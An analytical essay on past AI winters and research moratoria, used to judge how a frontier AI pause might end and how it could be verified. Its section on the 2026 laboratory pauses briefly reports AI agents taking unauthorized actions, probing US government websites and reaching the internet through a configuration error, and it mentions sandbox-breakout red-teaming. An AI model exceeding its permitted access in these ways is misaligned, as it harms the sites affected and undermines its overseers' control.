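In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a distant ancestor of today's language models, with US military funding. *Between the Booms*, an article by the computing historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a machine with a 400-pixel camera and a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which changed automatically as the machine processed examples. Rosenblatt's rivals preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit logical rules.

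In 1969 two of those rivals, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, showed that a network with a single layer of weights cannot recognise certain patterns. Take a unit that multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To switch on when exactly one input is 1, and stay off otherwise, it would need

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and θ ≥ 0

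If each weight is above θ, their sum is above 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, the sum is also above θ, which contradicts the requirement that it be θ or less. A network with more layers can do the task, but researchers at the time had no established way to train one.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the official history, which holds that the proofs meant researchers had to abandon neural networks. He argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own authority and system for allocating resources. Researchers in the area could and did interpret the results in other ways. If Olazaran is right, the decline had less to do with the technology's prospects than people usually think. It was still far from random, because single-layer networks really were limited.

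The decline was close to total within computer science. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, all by people with degrees from MIT or Stanford. The major textbooks of the era covered only symbolic methods. One from 1983 contained two sentences on networks that start with random connections, explaining why it left them out.

Neural network research continued outside computer science, among engineers who called it pattern recognition and psychologists who did it as part of cognitive science. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland worked with Geoffrey Hinton in a group that, according to the Association of American Universities, depended on sustained support from the Department of Defense and two civilian agencies. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, a method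 that calculates how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly.

Seventeen years had passed since Minsky and Papert's book, and neural network research recovered only partially. A 1995 textbook that became the standard gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters, and they stayed marginal until the 2010s.

### The British cut

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field who had spent about two months on it. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) opens with the survey and includes replies from other scientists. Lighthill found respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer studies of the nervous system, but he was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which he called building robots. He blamed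 many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. For example, a robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10^20 possible 20-step plans, far too many to check one by one.

The council had other reasons for wanting a review. Howe's insider account, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), reports that the founders of the AI group at Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre, had fallen out and that the council knew. The council was also worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archives to show that the council steered the supposedly independent report at the outset. A quarrel in one department is little evidence of AI's prospects, so this cut is a slightly better test of the effects of halting research than it first appears. But Lighthill also reported that most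 researchers were themselves disappointed.

According to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Among those who had left, one founder had moved to Sussex and two leading researchers had joined Edinburgh's computer science department. Work on a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts continued until 1976, and Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977.

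The department, which had shrunk to four academics, also produced Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Britain responded to the Japanese project with the Alvey programme of 1983, which restored the department's funding and paid for its rapid expansion.

### The American cuts, and whether there was a first winter

The best natural experiment of the period began when Congress, because of the Vietnam War, limited the Defense Department to supporting research with a direct military use. Congress was worried about the military's influence on universities, and its decision had almost nothing to do with AI's prospects. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the restriction to 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973.

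The restriction did not stop much AI research, so it offers little evidence about the effects of a halt. DARPA, the military's research agency, paid for most American work on AI. Around 1970 it began to demand more reports and more tangible results, but its funding of the three leading university laboratories barely fell. Robotics suffered more after Lighthill's report and a similar American review.

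DARPA began its speech recognition programme in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years. It had intended to continue for another five, but ended the programme partly because people disagreed about whether the systems had met their targets. IBM kept working on speech recognition, and two of the programme's researchers, James and Janet Baker, had moved there in 1975. DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech research in 1984, and many of the same institutions took part.

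Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s. Its main evidence is the membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

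These figures are good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence about research capacity, because joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. Britain had a real decline, and Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories with DARPA contracts would have felt any American slowdown most. Those laboratories are the better comparison for a pause, since frontier AI also depends on a few organisations with very expensive computers. If governments stopped frontier training, the number of people interested in AI might still rise.

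### The collapse of expert systems

Haigh does think there was a winter after the boom of the 1980s. During the boom, companies bought expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions by applying hundreds of rules. The best-known one configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Many of the programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the main AI programming language. DARPA also planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, and total US federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

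At a conference in 1984, Yale's Drew McDermott warned of a worst case in which the flagship projects failed, start-ups closed and everyone hurriedly renamed their research. Much of this then happened. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Expert systems turned out to need specialists to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987.

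Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. One DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Yet Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which mostly hurt graduate students and postdocs.

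Companies also kept using the technology. They sold rule-based software as "business logic", and more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, according to a 1997 estimate. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because patent rules changed. In South Korea, AI funding and publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

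South Korea differed from the United States in too many ways to serve as the comparison group in a natural experiment. The American collapse is also a poor guide to a pause, including the 25 years that conferences took to recover, because buyers left over a product that had failed to live up to its promises.

### How quickly researchers recovered once money returned

The length of an AI winter mostly measures how long funders stayed away, so it is not a reversal time. What researchers achieved after the funders came back is a closer equivalent.

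| Work | Support fell | Support returned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at Edinburgh | 1973 | 1983 | Academic staff rose from 4 to 15, and the university's computing departments shared a top research rating in 1989 |
| DARPA speech recognition | 1976 | 1984 | One contractor, Dragon Systems, demonstrated a 5,000-word system for continuous speech in 1990 |

In both cases researchers were doing strong work about six years after funding returned, and perhaps sooner, since a rating or a demonstration comes after the work behind it. Neither group started from nothing. Edinburgh still had its four academics, and the Bakers, who founded Dragon in 1982, had worked on speech for private companies during most of the years without DARPA funding.

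Money also returned faster than skilled people did. In the boom of 1984, anyone who could claim a few months' experience in AI could find a well-paid job. A shortage of specialists pushed up wages, which made it harder for companies to keep their expert systems running. Something similar could happen after a long international pause, when many laboratories would compete for the same experienced people.

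### Graphics chips and the jump of 2012

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition competition. The best entry had missed the right label in its first five guesses for about 28% of images in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AlexNet missed about 15%, and the winning network in 2015 missed less than 4%.

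AlexNet ran on two graphics chips that Nvidia had made for computer games. Sara Hooker uses this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) to argue that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. She notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats and other objects, and that a year later a team did the same task with four graphics chips and two ordinary cores.

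The revival of neural networks looks a lot like a hardware overhang. While most of the field ignored neural networks, gamers paid for steadily better chips, and progress jumped when researchers began using them. Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no good example, so this may be a better one than any he considered.

This surplus differs from the overhang that people expect after a pause, however. No rule kept researchers from using the chips. Nvidia had made them practical for general computing only in 2007, so the surplus had existed for about five years at most. For most of the time since 1986, researchers had too little computing power.

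The two chips used to train AlexNet in 2012 cost about $500 each. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same power would have cost about $1 million in 1992 and $1 billion in 1972. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The perceptron controversy* also thinks that neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon if they had arrived 20 years earlier. A rich laboratory might have found the money by 1992, but it would not have had ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training pictures. The neglect of neural networks after 1969 may therefore have delayed AlexNet by much less than the dates suggest.

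The ideas survived, though researchers sometimes had to find them again. Hooker notes that researchers had worked out versions of back-propagation well before 1986. Neural networks designed for images dated from around 1980, and in 1996 a company was selling cheque-reading machines that used them. Once the hardware was ready, old ideas could spread fast. Haigh retells a story from 2009, when Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

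Another difference is that gamers bought the chips regardless of what happened to AI, so an AI winter could not slow their improvement. A pause on training, however, might slow today's chip supply and change how chips are designed. If companies could keep serving existing models during the pause, chip makers would have more reason to build chips for inference than for training. By Hooker's argument, the methods that did best after the pause might then be the ones that suited those chips.

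### What carries over to a pause

After the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, funders had no proven method to return to. Expert systems had already shown their limits, and even in 2012 most researchers were not yet convinced that large neural networks would work. After a pause, by contrast, developers and investors would already know that the existing methods worked. Funding would probably return within months unless people expected another pause, and the first large training runs could start as soon as the chips and staff were in place.

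Ideas might also be harder to preserve under a ban than they were during the AI winters, when researchers were free to move to another department, company or country, or to call their work something else. According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, "informatics" and "machine learning" were among the names they used to keep their funding. Work that needed little equipment survived best, as it probably would under a pause on large training runs. Because researchers can easily rename their work, a rule has to define what it restricts by the computation a developer performs or the capability of the model.

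A field can recover without its old leaders regaining their position. Symbolic AI had made MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon dominant, but the groups that revived neural networks were mostly in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano, Switzerland. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. The comparison with a pause is imperfect, because the old leaders had chosen the wrong method rather than been made to stop. Still, when research resumed at full speed, the people who had kept working on neural networks were ahead, and after a unilateral pause the companies that had never stopped would be in that position.

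## Temporary moratoria on research and how they ended

Scientists and governments have sometimes halted successful research because they feared its possible consequences. These moratoria resemble a pause on frontier AI more closely than the AI winters do, and the people who began them usually expected them to be short. Several ended within about three years, but others never did.

### From 60 days to 34 years

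| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists could assess or contain the hazards | About two years | US safety guidelines replaced it |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | 34 years so far | It has not ended |
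| Human reproductive cloning in California, 1998 | Five years | Indefinite | The legislature made the ban permanent |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Indefinite | Parliament voted to close all reactors |
| Bird flu transmission research, 2012 | 60 days | One year | The researchers ended it themselves |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | Three years and two months | Case-by-case review replaced it |
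| The same kind of research, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Longer than 120 days | Officials missed the deadline |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They could not show that the work was safe, so they ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax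 them a few years later, when no harm had appeared. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, so the delay did the field little lasting damage.

In late 2011, the public learned that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments time to discuss it. They extended the pause and lifted it in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose in many countries. Scientists funded by the US had to wait for new US rules before resuming.

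In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government paused new funding for such studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a system for reviewing each proposal separately. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding again, this time for a broader class of dangerous experiments.

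The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 ended much more abruptly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first, so for the last 20 months little more than restraint kept the three countries from testing. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it conducted a test on 1 September. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

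The American halt to nuclear test explosions, which began in 1992, shows that a pause can be lifted much faster than the work can resume. A president could order a test tomorrow, but the time needed to prepare it would depend on what the government wanted to learn. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, estimated in 2017 that a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare, even with waivers from some of the usual rules. A test with full instruments would take two to three years, and one meant to develop a new weapon about five. In October 2025 Trump said that he had ordered testing to resume, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

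### The laboratory pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) on its newest models intended for release. The halt lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In August it moved work on its Astra model, which it suspected had a critical level of hacking ability, to more secure systems. Other work stayed paused, with no set end date, until it could meet the new security standard.

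Very little of OpenAI's computing power stood idle, although the company wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company restricted Astra. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which took up about 85% of the freed chips. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2%. The measures delayed particular runs, but research at the laboratory as a whole barely paused. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, and Astra went on sale on 3 September.

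OpenAI announced a broader halt on 25 September. One of its research models had gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and the company had also been reviewing incidents in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume training its latest models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, though the halt may have begun some days before it.

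In the meantime, OpenAI had tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments and had fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also moved training and evaluation into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. But OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in its systems earlier in the year, and Reuters reported that they had not verified the fixes for those vulnerabilities.

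Anthropic also paused some training, stopping work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It disclosed the pause only around the start of September, after it had resumed most of the work, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In August it was still arguing that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

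Anthropic's formal policy was a poor guide to its actions. It had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if they outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, a few months before it paused.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, from November to at least January, is the only one of these pauses that did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell, and the AI Futures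 Project estimates that the delay hardly matters either way.

It is also hard to tell what rivals gained. OpenAI said its September halt came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it was arguing for shared limits that would bind its competitors, which gave it a reason to stress the disadvantage. The two-week halt and the six days after the September announcement add up to less than three weeks. Even with a few extra days for an earlier stop, a rival could have gained only about a month on the affected models, and probably less, because OpenAI's other research continued.

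Anthropic slowed down at roughly the same time as OpenAI, more likely because of its own incidents than to match a competitor. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether another developer sped up, because developers do not publish their training schedules. The US government did not make the September halt national.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that decides for itself when to stop and restart can act quickly, as OpenAI did, but it can also restart too soon, and its competitors can't plan around its decisions.

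### Whether a pause would be extended by default

The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. He thought the merits of a brief pause were uncertain, but that an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

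Barnett described three ways governments could stop AI development indefinitely. They might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause, as he thinks Germany did with its reactors. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, even though it remained legal. His example of this is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

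Barnett expected a pause to be extended by default because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination, and no ordinary test would rule that out. If companies had to prove safety before a pause could end, he doubted they could do it in six months, and perhaps not in decades. He also thought a hardware overhang would make people more reluctant to lift a pause the longer it lasted, because they would expect a larger jump in capability when it ended.

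The argument about proof applies to some pauses but not others. None of the moratoria in the table ended because someone had proved the work safe. The scientists at Asilomar stopped asking whether recombinant DNA was safe and instead asked which precautions each experiment needed. In 2017, the US government similarly replaced a general halt with a review of each project. An AI pause could end this way if its rules listed specific safeguards and named someone to check them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is much more vulnerable to Barnett's objection because it requires scientific consensus.

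A condition can also be too easy to meet. OpenAI's only condition was that it be confident in its safeguards, and it met that condition within days. The flu researchers also judged for themselves when their pause had served its purpose, although it lasted six times as long as planned. People who want to resume their work have a motive to find that a condition has been met, while officials who would be blamed for an accident and gain little from a success have the opposite motive. The length of a pause may therefore depend as much on who decides as on how the condition is worded.

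Demand for the halted activity probably matters even more. The United States could stop testing nuclear weapons because it had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, and it learned to maintain its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Few people wanted to clone a human being. Germany's three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident is a weaker example of a temporary measure becoming permanent than it seems, because an earlier government had decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident, so the moratorium led back to the older policy.

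By contrast, biologists were eager to return to their experiments, and the Soviet leadership wanted to test new weapons. Companies and investors would want to resume frontier AI development at least as much, which makes a premature end to a pause more likely than Barnett's argument suggests. But a strong desire to resume does not guarantee that a pause will end. German power companies had invested billions of euros in their reactors and still could not prevent the nuclear phase-out.

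The nuclear moratorium of 1958 also counts against the idea that an overhang would discourage people from lifting a pause. The Soviet Union prepared its tests before announcing them, then carried out more than 50 in about two months. For the Soviet leadership, a stock of untried weapons was a reason to resume. A government with idle chips and promising new methods might be tempted to end a pause for the same reason.

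Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would be very hard to sustain, because training costs keep falling and any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. He also predicts that governments would keep extending the pause. Both can be true, because a pause can remain law in cautious countries after others have stopped obeying it. The cautious countries would then give up the benefits of AI and still face the danger from AI built elsewhere.

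### How much the cases can settle

Three of the seven earlier pauses in the table became indefinite, leaving out the 2025 funding pause, whose outcome is not yet settled. Even if the seven were a random sample of independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of pauses that become indefinite would run from about 10% to 82%, which is wider than Barnett's own range.

These moratoria are not a random sample, because they are all famous and Barnett chose some of them to illustrate his argument. A laboratory that quietly stops a project for two weeks leaves little trace. The cases are also not independent, since both nuclear test halts involved the same weapons programme and the 2012 bird flu pause helped shape the 2014 funding pause.

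The count also depends on the definitions. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, and 1962 was the busiest year of nuclear testing in history, but Barnett lists the moratorium among those that became indefinite bans because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests above ground. He also says the government quickly lifted the 2014 funding pause, although it lasted more than three years, which would be a very long time in AI. Including bans on industries would add more indefinite cases. For example, governments agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 and planned to review it by 1990, but it is still in force.

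A few cases are enough to disprove claims about what always happens. Researchers have resumed dangerous work without proof that it was safe, so moratoria are not always extended. A halt planned for nine months has lasted 34 years, so a short planned length does not guarantee a short pause. But the cases are not enough to determine how long the American test halt would have lasted if the Soviet Union had survived, or whether Germany would have kept its reactors if officials had written the moratorium differently. An estimate of how long an AI pause would last has to rest mainly on who would want to end it and who would have the power to do so.

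The laboratory pauses of 2026 are an even more selective sample. The public knows only about the pauses that companies chose to disclose, and both companies that disclosed pauses that summer were preparing to go public at the time. All the completed pauses were short, covered only part of a company's work and ended when the company chose. They are good evidence that a developer can restart within days or weeks, but we can learn almost nothing from them about an international pause of several years.

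### Whether a pause can be repeated

The first item on Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire is that it comes too early. People would then conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

Much of the rest of his list concerns a pause that fails or is badly designed. Poorly written regulations might make companies spend their effort on paperwork instead of safety. Development might move underground, to less careful countries or into exempt military programmes, and parties to a treaty might cheat. Even a successful pause could cause a recession, prolong the dangers of existing AI that better systems might have reduced, create an overhang or leave behind a powerful system of control. The campaign for a pause could also do harm, by polarising opinion or driving AI companies to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. Finally,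 a short moratorium might become a permanent ban.

Supporters of a pause reply that many of these outcomes are failures that a proper global pause would avoid. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help a government that has to choose before it knows which kind of pause it will get. The government should weigh each outcome by its probability, just as it should with the risks of continuing.

They also reply that doing something once makes it easier to do again. Governments would already have the legal powers, the inspectors and some experience of what went wrong. Whether this outweighs the risk of a backlash depends on how much more valuable a later pause would be. Let V₁ be the value of pausing now and V₂ the value of pausing later. Suppose that the chance of getting the later pause is p₀ if nobody pauses now and p₁ if they do. Ignoring any other effects on the later pause, it is better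 to pause now when

V₁ > (p₀ − p₁)V₂

If a later pause would be worth four times as much as one now, pausing now is still the better choice unless it reduces the chance of the later pause by more than 25 percentage points. If the later pause would be worth 20 times as much, a reduction of more than five points makes pausing now the worse choice. Bostrom's worry was therefore much stronger in 2023, when researchers had less to gain from stopping, than it is now. If an early pause makes a later one more likely, the worry disappears.

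The history of biology mostly supports the view that pauses can be repeated. Research on dangerous pathogens has gone through three pauses in 13 years, each broader than the one before. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, which is the reaction Bostrom fears. But two other signatories, Berg and David Baltimore, joined a 2015 call to hold off on editing the genes of future children. New alarms partly explain the repeated pauses. Laboratory accidents preceded the 2014 pause, and the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 preceded the 2025 one. Governments might have imposed both even if the flu researchers had never stopped in 2012.

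The Soviet Union's breach of the moratorium on nuclear tests turned President Kennedy against informal promises, but not against every kind of pause. In March 1962 he said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", and that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. Seventeen months later he signed the treaty banning tests above ground, which did not need inspectors because other countries could detect such tests from a distance.

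People on both sides also cite COVID-19. Lockdowns became unpopular, and opponents are now better organised to resist new ones, but governments learned how to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly. The backlash is weak evidence of how the public would react to a halt in AI training, because most people would hardly notice one if they could keep using existing models. It would be better evidence of how they would react to a ban on using AI.

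OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused twice within a few months. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, as The Next Web reported. So far, pausing once has not made either company unwilling to pause again. However, these pauses were short enough to do fairly little commercial harm, and a company that had lost its best customers during a six-month halt might be less willing to repeat it.

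A company or country that pauses alone can do so only a limited number of times, because each pause uses up part of its lead. If a company were three months ahead and its rivals kept going, it would lose almost half of that lead in a full halt of six weeks. It could do this twice before they drew level. Countries that pause together do not lose their leads this way, so they could repeat a pause more often if each still trusted the others to stop.

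## How long monitoring built for a pause would last

Countries will keep to a joint pause only while each can check that the others have stopped. The institutions, inspections and technical devices for checking this make up a verification regime. The regime might break down while it was still needed, leaving countries that complied exposed to one that cheated. Or governments might keep it after the danger had passed, and a temporary pause would leave permanent surveillance behind. Terms that guard against one of these failures can make the other more likely.

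### What inspectors would check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most monitoring plans start by finding and counting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty under which nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Governments would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, intelligence and tip-offs, and would track new ones from the factory. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

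At each site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the owner's declared jobs to check the declarations. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. There are precedents for such close monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

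Research is harder to inspect than training. The draft treaty relies partly on how few people could do the forbidden research, by its estimate thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows, since a new method would suggest that someone had been doing restricted research.

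*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a report on how to build a "pause button", proposes a global register of chip production, a record of who holds each chip, and identity checks on cloud customers. It also proposes offline licensing, which licenses each chip for a set number of operations. After that, the chip stops or slows down until a regulator issues a new licence. Existing chips could get this through a software update within a year, but an owner with enough resources might tamper with it. Sealed hardware would be more secure but needs several more years of research.

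Another of their ideas, limiting how fast chips can exchange data, is already becoming less effective. Google DeepMind has shown that developers can spread a large training run across chips using about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need. In-person inspections depend less on new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could start immediately if countries allowed access to their data centres.

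### Terms for leaving and ending

Treaties rarely specify when their purpose has been achieved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. The table compares Finke's recommendation with the draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

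| Proposal | Duration | How a country could leave | What would end the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Unlimited, with a review every three years | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Possibly a long record of success in alignment research, expert consensus and controls on misuse |
| Finke | Five years, with an optional two more | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties accept |
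| Plan A | A deal in 2029, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Either side could destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own in return | A planned restart in 2040 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause as temporary and suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise its compute limit.

Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The draft treaty requires longer notice so that inspectors can certify that the departing country can no longer build dangerous AI. It describes this requirement as going beyond anything readily found in earlier treaties. A country that had caught a rival cheating would have to give up its own ability to build dangerous AI to leave legally, so it might expel the inspectors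 instead. The other parties could then respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out a different weakness in Plan A, which lets two rivals cripple each other's economies but has no procedure for settling disputes before they do so. In the scenario, regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the American and Chinese presidents shout at each other until they reach a bargain. The critic doubts that either government would sign on those terms. A co-author of the plan replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better mechanism. He or she also argued that even muddling through with open research would be better than the present situation.

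### How growing compute could end an agreement early

A regime can also fail because cheating becomes easier while the inspections stay the same. Gan models two countries that have paused, one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has a response window, w, in which to find out and restart before it is overtaken.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's main scenario. While both countries comply, the capability gap stays the same but their compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that began later would have more chips and catch up sooner. The window falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

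Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of finding it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Let C be what a country gains from cooperating, T what it gains from cheating without an answer, and R what it gets from an open race. To deter cheating, m must be at least

ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

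A country will not pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. If each unit of m costs η, then m can be at most (C − R)/η. In the example T is 3.2, C is 2.5, R is 1 and η is 27. This makes ξ about 0.383 and the highest affordable m about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least

0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The window falls below that length after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but the countries would no longer be willing to pay for inspections.

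| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months instead of no time | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

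Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Cheaper monitoring reduces the necessary window to about 3.4 months. The model stops applying at month 31.8, which does not mark a collapse, because by then a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends.

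These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and assumed that the follower would have 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. Gan also assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The calculation leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which could matter more to governments than the money. It also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in Gan's simulation the leader still finishes first after the pause ends on schedule.

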